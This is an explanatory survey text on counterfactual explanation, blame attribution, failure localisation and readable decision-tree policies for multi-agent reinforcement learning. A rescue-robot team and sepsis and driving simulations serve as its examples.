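Contribution scores are averages over many episodes, but an accident investigator has one mission to explain. Suppose that robot 2 turned away from the fire, and that robots 1 and 2 never lifted the beam. The investigator wants to know whether the casualty would have got out if robot 2 had stayed and put out the fire, and if so, how. Less heat might have made the beam easier to reach, or robot 1 might have seen that the fire was out and gone to the beam. A developer might improve heat protection in the first case and train robot 1 further in the second.

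### Replaying a mission with the same luck

A structural causal model treats every state and every action as the output of a fixed function. The inputs are the direct causes and a noise term U, which stands for everything left to chance:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, all actions at t, Uₜ)

Aᵢₜ = gᵢ(Sₜ, Uᵢₜ)

Fixing the noise values determines the whole course of the mission. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator whose randomness all comes from a recorded seed, so an analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and run it forward again.

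They also show why watching an agent isn't enough to tell what it is following. They trained one agent in a small maze where the reward was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996, so it seemed to be heading for the reward. When they set the reward's position independently of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had been following the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position, stayed at 0.996.

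Nobody has the seed of a real mission, so the explainer has to infer the noise from the record. Suppose water puts out fires like this one in 50% of cases and foam in 80%. Robot 2 used water, and it failed. To ask whether foam would have worked, let U be a random number between 0 and 1, where a high number means an easy fire. Water works if U is above 0.5, and foam works if U is above 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

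1. Infer the noise from the record. Water failed, so U was at most 0.5.
2. Change the action from water to foam and leave everything else alone.
3. Replay the mission with the inferred noise. Foam works if U is between 0.2 and 0.5, which is three fifths of the remaining range, so the answer is 60%.

A fresh simulation would give 80%. The replay gives a lower figure because water failed on this fire, which is evidence that the fire was hard to put out. For a long mission, a program samples many sets of noise values that fit the record, replays the mission with each set and averages the outcomes.

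### Splitting an effect between the agents and their surroundings

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use such replays to find the route by which an action would have changed the outcome. Their method combines an action from one version of the mission with the agents' later responses from another. For robot 2 and the fire, the possible combinations might look like this:

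| Version of the mission | Robot 2 at the fire | What the robots do afterwards | Chance of freeing the casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Turns away | They stay clear of the beam | 0 |
| Alternative | Puts it out | Robots 1 and 2 go to the beam | 0.9 |
| Changed responses only | Turns away | Robots 1 and 2 go to the beam in spite of the heat | 0.3 |
| Changed action only | Puts it out | They stay clear of the beam | 0 |

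Write τ for the record, Y for the outcome, τ(Y) for the recorded outcome and a for the alternative action. Yₐ is the outcome if robot 2 does a and everyone responds. Y_I is the outcome if robot 2 sticks to its original action but all the robots afterwards act as they would have after a. The decomposition uses three quantities:

- The total counterfactual effect is the alternative outcome minus the recorded one, E[Yₐ | τ] − τ(Y). Here it is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.
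- The total agent-specific effect is what changes if only the later responses change, E[Y_I | τ] − τ(Y). Here it is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.
- The reverse state-specific effect starts from the alternative mission and takes back the action's direct influence on the surroundings, while the robots go on acting as if it had happened. It equals E[Y_I | τ] − E[Yₐ | τ], here 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

The theorem is that the first equals the second minus the third:

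Total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the example, the effect is 0.9 = 0.3 − (−0.6), so a third of it runs through the robots' responses and two thirds through the fire. The proof takes one line, because E[Y_I | τ] appears in both terms on the right and cancels.

Most of the benefit requires both a cooler room and robots that go to the beam. This is why the two parts don't add up to 0.9 if we measure the influence of the surroundings with the bottom row of the table, where only the action changes. That seemingly more natural measure gives 0, so the sum is only 0.3.

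The theorem counts this shared benefit as an effect of the surroundings, but the same algebra also works starting from the bottom row, which attributes the whole 0.9 to the robots' responses and none to the fire. An investigator should therefore look at all four outcomes before reporting that two thirds of the effect ran through the fire.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician, also simulated, accepts or overrides it. In one failed course of treatment, the clinician accepted antibiotics and mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had replaced the ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the course would have had about an 82% chance of succeeding. Of this total effect of 0.82, 0.446 (54.4%) runs through the patient's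 state and 0.374 (45.6%) through how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to apportion blame. A clinician should be able to foresee what a drug does to the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond, especially if its current version is new to her. She would then bear 73.5% of the blame for her action, made up of the 54.4% that runs through the patient's state and about 19% that runs through her own later decisions. The remaining 26.5% runs through the AI's responses. The figure depends on what the clinician could foresee, which the calculation can't establish. If she had worked with the same AI for years, a court might reasonably hold her responsible for the AI's share as well.

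### Dividing the agents' share

Dividing the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI requires the effect that passes through one agent alone. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group a year earlier, defines this effect. In its definition, a chosen group of agents act as they would have after the alternative action, while all the others repeat their recorded actions. The original action stays in place, so any change in the outcome comes from the chosen group's responses.

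They wanted to avoid crediting an AI for a colleague's decision. A different recommendation may look much better in a replay only because the clinician would have overridden it. This was common in their sepsis simulations. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of the AI's most influential alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. At full trust, the clinician never overrides the AI, so the effect through the clinician fell to zero.

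These separate effects don't add up to the agents' total effect. In the rescue example, sending either robot to the beam alone frees nobody, so each separate effect is 0, but sending both robots has an effect of 0.3. The sum can also be too large, when either of two agents could have produced the change alone. Among 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis treatments, the sum of the two separate effects differed from the total by up to 95%.

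Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, treating the effect that passes through each group of agents as that group's payoff. Robots 1 and 2 each get 0.15 and robot 3 gets 0, for a total of 0.3.

The method gives a score of zero to any agent that can affect the world only through other agents' movements. In one test, a language model acted as planner, telling two simulated robots which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent that robot to a different delivery point, but the planner still scored zero. The method sets the robots' movements directly, so changing the planner's instructions as well makes no difference. For the same reason, a robot that only relays messages would score zero even if its message had sent the whole team the wrong way.

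The method can also divide the surroundings' share among the steps of the episode. It estimates how much knowing the chance outcome at each step would improve a prediction of this share, then divides the share in the same proportions. In the sepsis case, it assigned nearly all of the share to the patient's state at step 13. This shows when chance determined the size of the effect, which may not be when the treatment did the damage. If nothing in the episode depends on chance, the method can't divide this share.

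### Why the same data allow different answers

The calculation for foam relied on the assumption that fires range from easy to hard to put out, and that a fire which resists foam also resists water. But perhaps water fails mainly on burning oil, which foam puts out easily. Suppose water works if U is above 0.5 and foam works if U is below 0.8. Water still succeeds in 50% of cases and foam in 80%, but foam works in every case where water fails, so the answer is 100% instead of 60%. More missions wouldn't show which assumption is right, because a robot can never use both on the same untouched fire.

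Researchers call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that several causal models fit all the data but give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this in their two papers by assuming noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the possible values of each variable can be ordered so that more noise never leads to a lower value, whatever the state and the actions. In the first model of the fire, the order is "burning, out", and a higher U never turns a success into a failure. The model with burning oil violates this assumption because a higher U can make water succeed and foam fail.

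With this assumption and a known order, there is only one answer. The data can't contradict the assumption, because every set of transition probabilities and policies fits some model that satisfies it, so support for it has to come from knowledge of how fires behave. When a variable has only two outcomes, either order gives the same answer. But many variables, such as a robot's choice between left, right and waiting, have more values and no natural order.

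Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong order in a game where six agents move up, down or straight ahead and the true causal model is known. The wrong order led to large errors, while small errors in the agents' estimated policies mattered much less. In the sepsis simulations, where nobody knows the true model, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar average results. This suggests that averages over thousands of cases depend little on the order, but the figure for the single case an investigator is examining may still depend on it.

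A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers that the data allow, which for foam is 60% to 100%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) takes a method that calculates such bounds directly, without going through the possible causal models, and extends it to uncertain transition probabilities. Calculating the bounds directly helps a great deal because even ten states and five actions allow 10⁵⁰ ways for chance to determine the next state. But the bounds can become too wide to be useful. If success depended on ten separate steps, each with a range of 60% to 100%, the range for the whole mission could run from 0.6% to 100%.

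### What the robots would have to record

The sepsis calculation uses every state and action in order, the probability of each next state, and both agents' policies. It assumes that both agents choose actions based on the full state. To apply it to three robots with partial views, an explainer would also need each robot's observations, internal memory and messages. The logs would need a common clock, because the causal model should include an arrow from robot 2's message to robot 1's departure only if the message arrived before robot 1 left.

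Robots could log the random numbers they use to choose actions, which would leave less noise to infer. They can't log the randomness in a slipping wheel or a gust of wind, so inferring that still requires a model of the environment.

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have reached similar conclusions about records. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the exact state, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. It found few studies that do this. A reader of a finished log can't tell whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), full execution records and reproducible environments made failures easier to locate in tests on TraceElephant, a collection of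 failed runs.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a tool that resamples one step of a run from the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. This is much easier with software agents than with robots, because a computer can restore a conversation or a set of files to an earlier state but can't undo physical changes such as fire damage to a building.

### Explaining a decision with a hundred simulated futures

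An explainer with a simulator can look for causes without writing down a structural causal model. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present CEMA, which explains the decisions of one agent among many. They tested it on self-driving cars. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, the car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works as follows:

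1. Go back to a moment before the decision.
2. Simulate 100 futures from there, varying the other vehicles' goals and movements within what the car could plausibly expect.
3. Compare the futures in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't.

The program uses the comparison to explain both the car's purpose and the outside cause of the lane change. To explain the purpose, it compares average rewards. If the futures with a lane change get the car to its destination six seconds sooner and are otherwise similar, the explanation is that changing lanes saves time. To explain the outside cause, the program fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle is slower than the car. The features with the largest weights count as the main causes. Here, the other vehicle was slowing down to turn right.

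CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios. With 20 vehicles and 180 features in the first scenario, it still identified the same causes, and it usually needed far fewer than 100 simulations. The experts had designed the driving system, so they knew its reasoning well.

In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones other people had written. Their trust in self-driving cars was slightly higher after they read explanations, but still low. Several said they would have preferred more cautious driving, which a better explanation wouldn't change.

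CEMA doesn't infer the chance events behind the recorded episode, so its 100 futures show only what tends to make the car change lanes in such a situation. The third step also relies on correlation. That works for these cars because the simulation samples the other vehicles' movements in advance, without letting them react to the car. Teammates do react to each other, so if robot 1 goes to the beam whenever robot 2 leaves the fire, the two moves will be correlated in the simulated futures, and CEMA could list robot 1's move as a reason for robot 2's decision when it was actually a result. Restricting the comparison to what happened before the decision would avoid this error.

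The method needs the recorded positions and movements of all the agents and a model that can simulate them, but no access to their networks. A person also has to choose the features, and in the published version the researchers translated each question into a precise query by hand.

### A language model that chooses the simulations

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which simulations to run. The model receives a description of the scene and the user's question. It can then add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a certain moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, it writes a provisional explanation. Once it has enough information, or after ten rounds, it writes the final explanation.

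One model was asked why a car had changed lanes in a simulated scene where another vehicle cut in. The model reran the scene twice, once preventing the other vehicle from cutting in and once removing it, and the car stayed in its lane both times. These runs are better evidence of why the car changed lanes than a plausible story about the original scene.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. They compared it with the same language models working without a simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations for correctness and for general quality, including completeness and trustworthiness. It also tried to predict the car's destination and next action from them. The first figure in each cell is without the simulator and the second is with AXIS:

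| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | General quality (1–5) | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

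Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, its result came from the round whose explanation had scored best for correctness and quality, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. A user wouldn't know which round was best. Predictions of the next action got worse for three models, and two of these fell below the 53% the judge scored with no explanation. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

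Some of the failures came from how the language models used the simulator. Around the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then base its explanation on that result alone. DeepSeek-V3 used removals and changed actions less, which are the most informative queries, and its explanations were the least correct of the five models' with AXIS. Models with up to 7 billion parameters copied text from their instructions. The judge also marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might not miss. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

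For the rescue team, AXIS would need a simulator that runs all three policies and lets the language model override any robot's actions. It would also need a program that turns the robots' raw actions into words such as "leaves the fire". Each query leads to a single run, which can be misleading when outcomes depend on chance. If the robots lift the beam in 70% of simulated missions, about three in ten single runs would wrongly suggest that they can't.

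### Finding the first robot to fail

So far the investigator has known which action to ask about. When a whole team fails, she may not know where the failure started, and the first robot to behave oddly may only have been the most sensitive to another robot's mistake. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, look for the original source of the failure in two stages.

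The first stage checks each robot separately for signs that its policy has become unstable. For the action a* that robot i currently prefers, the program calculates a cost that is low when the robot is nearly certain:

J(o) = −log πᵢ(a* | o)

It then changes the observation o by a small amount η and compares the new cost with a straight-line forecast from the slope ∇J:

Error = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o)·η]

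Suppose robot 2 stays at the fire with probability 0.90, so J is 0.11. Based on the slope, a slightly different heat reading should raise J to 0.13. Instead, the probability drops to 0.70 and J rises to 0.36, an error of 0.23. If the error in fault-free missions rarely exceeds 0.05, the program flags robot 2. The first robot flagged is the initial suspect.

The second stage checks this suspect with the help of a central critic. The program calculates how the critic's estimate of robot i's return responds to small changes in robot j's action. Let g be the slope of robot i's expected loss with respect to that action, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. The sign of

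D = gᵀHg

shows whether the harm grows faster or slower than the deviation. If a small deviation by robot 1 costs robot 2 one point and a deviation twice as large costs it three, D is positive and robot 2 amplifies robot 1's mistake.

The program works backwards from the suspect. For every other robot, it adds up how abnormal that robot's own error was in the preceding steps, counting only steps with a positive D and giving recent ones more weight. It moves to the robot with the highest total and repeats the search from there, until no other robot has a noticeable influence. It also draws a diagram of the results, in which arrows between the robots are labelled with the strength and timing of each influence.

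In one test, five agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and the researchers disrupted agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's own error was still small. The second stage traced the problem back to agent 3.

Shefin and colleagues ran 500 episodes of this game with three agents and with five, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft II battle between two groups of three units. They used two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. The table shows how often each stage identified the disrupted agent:

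| Task and training algorithm | First stage alone | Both stages | Wrong first suspects corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% | 66.9% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% | 66.7% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% | 40.1% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% | 48.6% |
| StarCraft, MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% | 70.8% |
| StarCraft, HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% | 67.7% |

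These success rates are high, but one row is odd. In StarCraft with MADDPG, correcting 70.8% of the wrong suspects should have raised accuracy from 84% to about 95%, but it rose only to 88.2%. The second stage may have overturned some correct answers, or some errors may have been of another kind. The failures were also artificial, since one agent was forced to take the worst available action for a few steps. A sensor that slowly loses calibration might never cause such a clear jump.

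To test the arrows in the diagram, the researchers disrupted the same agent at moments when the critic indicated a strong and growing influence on a teammate, and at moments when it didn't. By the method's own error measure, the teammate stayed unstable longer in the first case in 71% to 82% of comparisons in the landmark game, but in only 55% to 60% in StarCraft, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers compared losses of team reward instead, the figures were between 48% and 62%. The arrows are therefore better at predicting how long a teammate's policy stays unstable than how much reward the team loses, which matters more to an investigator.

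The first stage needs each robot's network, its observations and a set of fault-free missions for comparison. Each robot could run this stage on board and send only the time of its first alarm. The second stage needs the critic and the whole team's situation and actions at every step. HATRPO doesn't produce a suitable critic, so Shefin and colleagues trained one afterwards on recorded episodes, which is possible only with joint records. A team that learned separately and kept separate logs would have to rely on the first stage. In these tests, that would have lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, but the investigator would have had no diagram of how the failure spread and no way to recognize a false first alarm.

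Even the first stage requires a common clock, because the suspect is the robot with the earliest alarm. In the example with five agents, the false alarm came only two steps after the disruption began. If the robots' clocks differed by a few steps, the wrong robot could become the suspect.

Shefin and colleagues assume that every failure starts with a single agent, which may not be true of this morning's mission. If robot 2 left the fire and robot 1 also dropped a tool it needed for the beam, the casualty would have got out only if both mistakes had been prevented. In another mission, preventing either of two mistakes might have been enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a ranking of culprits can't distinguish these cases, and instead uses replays to find the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution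 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that analysts who disagree about the right strategy can reasonably blame different steps and agents for the same failed run.

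## Policies simple enough to read

An investigator who has traced a failure to robot 2 still has to work out from its neural network why it acted as it did. This would be easier if the robot used a policy that people could read. Such a policy is usually a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an action. The first question for robot 2 might be whether the fire is still burning. If it isn't, the robot goes to the beam. If it is, the next question is whether the robot has been there for more than ten minutes. If so, it leaves, and otherwise it keeps spraying.

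If the robot runs this tree, the answers to the tree's questions explain exactly why it left. If it runs a network and the tree is only a copy, the tree explains the robot's behaviour only where both choose the same action.

Researchers mostly get such trees by copying a trained network, because learning a tree directly from rewards often works badly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared the two approaches on a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 simulated runs, a tree trained directly scored 104 out of 200. A tree copied from a network scored 200, though it contained only one question. So a tree can be good enough for the task even when direct training fails to produce it.

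### How small errors grow

A developer can copy a network into a decision tree by recording the situations the network meets and the action it takes in each, then fitting the tree to the records. This resembles ordinary supervised learning, except that the tree's actions affect which situations it meets next. One wrong action can lead to a situation the network never met. The records contain no example of what to do there, so the tree will probably make another mistake.

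Suppose a copy of robot 1's policy is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 situations that the network meets. In the worst case, it is lost after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. These are the average numbers of mistakes per mission:

| Length of mission | If every step were a separate example | If the copy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |

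Doubling the length of the mission nearly quadruples the mistakes in the last column. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in general, a copy with error rate ε can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps, compared with Tε if the steps were independent.

More records of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues used a person's example laps to train a program to steer a racing kart on a track it could fall off. The kart kept falling off however many laps the program learned from, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained to imitate it never learned what to do when it was already up against one, and got stuck.

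### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert can be a person, a planning program or a trained network:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first copy on the records.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier records and train a new copy on everything.
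5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best in a test.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A kart trained with an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the copies trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

DAgger guarantees that the performance gap between the copy and the expert grows at most in proportion to u·T·ε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong step can ruin the rest of the mission, u is about as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

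To use this procedure on a robot, the developer must be able to run the copy, normally in a simulator, and query the original network about situations it never encountered, so logs alone are not enough. If the network has memory, each query must include the copy's whole history. The tree usually has no memory, so any information it needs about the past, such as the time spent at the fire, must be one of its input features.

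### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Turning the wrong way in an empty corridor counts as much as driving off the top of a stairwell. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, follows the same loop but draws its training examples in proportion to a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s under its own policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the difference equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Robot 3's corridor scored 0.5 and its stairwell 17. If the records contain 100 corridor states for every stairwell state, DAgger trains on the stairwell 1% of the time and VIPER 25% of the time.

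VIPER therefore shares that score's weakness. Adding the off switch from the earlier example would again reduce the stairwell's share to about 1%. For networks that don't produce Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

They tested the method on the video game Pong, using features such as the position and speed of the ball. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect:

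| Score | Nodes with DAgger | Nodes with VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

A decision tree with 769 nodes is too large to take in at a glance, but a computer can check it. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that searches for logical counterexamples then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, then proved that the new tree never loses, a check that took less than five seconds.

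The original network did not have this fault, although it may have had others that nobody could find. A developer who deploys the tree can repair the fault, but one who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

### Two good trees that fail together

Simple policies that each copy one agent's network well can still work badly as a team. Suppose two robots have to search a kitchen and a ward, one room each. Their networks send the robot nearer the kitchen there and the other to the ward. A decision tree that tests only one distance can't compare the two robots' distances, so each robot's tree sends it to the kitchen if the kitchen is within ten metres and to the ward otherwise. If both robots are within ten metres of the kitchen, they both search it and neither searches the ward.

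| Missions out of 100 | Robots within ten metres of the kitchen | What the trees do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | One | Search both rooms |
| 10 | Both | Both search the kitchen |
| 10 | Neither | Both search the ward |

In each of the 20 failures, one robot makes the same choice as its network and the other doesn't. If the robots are wrong equally often, each tree is wrong in only 10 missions, so it is 90% accurate, but the two trees together fail in 20. A tree paired with a network might fail in fewer than 10, because the robot using the network could change course when it detected the other robot heading for the same room.

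Cruder trees would work better here. If robot 1 always searched the kitchen and robot 2 always searched the ward, the pair would never fail, although each tree might match its network in only half of the missions.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways of extending VIPER to teams. The simpler one, IVIPER, copies one agent at a time into a decision tree while the others keep their networks. It also calculates the weights assuming that the teammates act as their networks would. The trees therefore don't act together until they are finished. Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER for teams that don't need to coordinate, or when only one agent needs a readable policy.

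MAVIPER trains the trees with regard to one another:

1. All the current trees act together in simulation, and the networks supply the actions that they would have taken.
2. For each agent, the program weights every state by how much the agent's worst action would cost, averaged over everything its teammates might do.
3. The trees grow one level at a time, in turn. Before adding a question to one tree, the program predicts which actions the finished trees will get right in each state, and drops the states where too few of them will.
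4. The program repeats this and keeps the set of trees that does best together.

The third step makes sense because robot 1 gains little from reaching the beam at the right moment if robot 2's tree sends robot 2 elsewhere.

The researchers tested both methods on three small simulated games, with trees at most six questions deep. In one game, two defenders must cover two targets against an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. Against a range of adversaries, trees four questions deep succeeded in 33% of episodes with IVIPER and 77% with MAVIPER. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target, while the MAVIPER defenders usually concentrated on one target each. In another game, agents had to cover three targets without colliding. The two methods' trees did about equally well alongside networks, but MAVIPER's did better as a team. In the third, a chase between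 predators and prey, MAVIPER was clearly better in only two of the settings.

MAVIPER is slow, however. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method called HYDRAVIPER. It gives each state a single weight for the whole team, equal to the agents' average Q-value for the networks' joint action minus their average Q-value for the worst joint action. All the trees then learn from the same examples, so the program can grow them separately while still prioritizing the moments when teamwork matters. HYDRAVIPER also holds back simulated runs for later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form, and uses most of the final tests on the most promising sets of trees.

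This table compares the methods on two of the small games and on simulated traffic lights in two German cities. The trees were four questions deep. Training times are in brackets and leave out the training of the networks:

| Task and measure | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three targets (penalty, lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 minutes) | 144.4 (5.9 hours) | 144.5 (3 minutes) |
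| Defending two targets (reward, higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 minutes) | 7.7 (3.3 hours) | 7.7 (20 minutes) |
| Cologne, 3 junctions (queue, lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (9.4 hours) | 25.9 (10.4 hours) | 16.7 (3.8 hours) |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions (queue, lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (21 hours) | 24.3 (14.5 hours) | 19.8 (3.1 hours) |

The saving in time is clear, but several differences in performance are within the margin of error, including those between the three methods in the defending game. Despite its joint training, MAVIPER did worse than IVIPER on traffic in both cities. Trees fitted only to records of the networks, without the repeated rounds or the weights, left queues more than seven times as long as the networks did.

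HYDRAVIPER has to compare all of a team's joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with team size. Chen and colleagues split the seven Ingolstadt junctions into two neighbouring groups, which reduced the largest set of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 and the training time by 20%, without making the queues noticeably longer. They believe seven is the largest coordinated team for which anyone has produced readable policies, but some traffic studies involve hundreds of junctions.

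All three methods need every agent's network and a simulator for the whole team. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER also need Q-values for joint actions, which usually come from a central critic. IVIPER can use each agent's own Q-values if the agents learned them. After training, each robot needs only its tree and its own observations.

### Small enough to read, close enough to trust

A decision tree four questions deep has at most 16 endings, or leaves, and a person can follow any decision in four steps. Harder tasks need far more leaves. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On the pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917, so even a tree too large to read easily lost more than half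 of the network's performance.

Ringer and Tokic then prune the trees. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least-visited parts, and reruns the policy to check that its reward hasn't fallen too far. The check is essential because a robot may rarely use the stairwell branch and still need it. One moon lander kept 90% of the network's score with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32. The rise from 62% to 78% may be chance, because scores varied so much between runs. They also warn that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, because a larger tree with clear questions can be easier to follow than a smaller tree with obscure questions.

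A tree can score well without explaining the network accurately. Another moon lander scored 233 as a tree and 149 as a network, and HYDRAVIPER's Ingolstadt trees left shorter queues than the networks did. Since these trees outperformed the networks they were copied from, they must have acted differently in some situations. To measure fidelity, a developer has to compare the two policies' actions in the same situations. VIPER is designed to give up some of this agreement where the choice of action matters little, so its tree may give the wrong reason for robot 3 turning round in a corridor.

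A tree that only explains the network and never acts can't compound its errors, so it should learn from the situations the network itself encounters. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) take this approach in *ReShap*, fitting their copies to 1,000 recorded episodes per game. On Atari games and similar tasks, trees generally worked better than two kinds of regression. For the Atari games, however, another network first reduces the screen to 16 features, so a test such as whether feature 7 is above 0.3 is readable only if somebody knows what feature 7 represents.

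Even a large decision tree can help explain a single action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to copy an agent's policy into a tree, takes the path that leads to the action, and has a language model put that path into words. One test is a rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An engineer heading east may be exploring or going to some rubble. The path can show which, because an exploring engineer's tree branches on unvisited rooms and not on rubble.

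Zhang and colleagues checked 20 explanations of such ambiguous moments for agents that put exploration first. Given the path, the language model correctly identified the strategy in 90% of cases but the immediate goal in only 35%. Given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, it never identified the strategy correctly. The researchers knew the right answers because the agents followed hand-written rules, but a tree can probably copy such rules more easily than it can copy a trained network. DAgger has to query the policy in new situations, so the method needs more than the observed behaviour that Zhang and colleagues describe.

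A readable tree for each robot doesn't make the team's plan readable. Three robots with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations of leaves, and the trees don't show which combinations occur. Robot 2's tree contains the rule to leave the fire after ten minutes, but not the reason, which is that robot 1 is usually waiting at the beam by then. Unlike an abstract policy graph, the tree also doesn't show what happens next.

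### Rules and named concepts

Logical rules can be shorter than trees because they can contain variables. For example, one rule could allow any robot to lift any beam if a second robot is beside it and no fire is burning nearby. A tree would need separate questions for every robot and every beam.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn such rules from records of trained agents. A person first supplies the vocabulary, such as "beside" and "burning". Inductive logic programming then searches for general rules that fit the recorded examples. The researchers tested this on a driving task at a junction, a cooperative warehouse and a game with an adversary. They propose four measures:

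- The activation rate is how well the rules for an action match what the agent actually does.
- Feature coverage is how much each named feature matters in the rules.
- Syntactic distance is how far two sets of rules differ in form.
- Semantic distance is how far they differ in meaning.

The activation rate measures fidelity separately for each action, which is useful because rules may describe "move forward" well and "lift" badly. The two distances can show whether an agent's policy is still changing during training, or whether two agents now follow similar rules. Veronese and colleagues use them to look for agreement and specialization in teams. Similar rules don't prove coordination, though, since the two robots that both went to the kitchen had identical rules.

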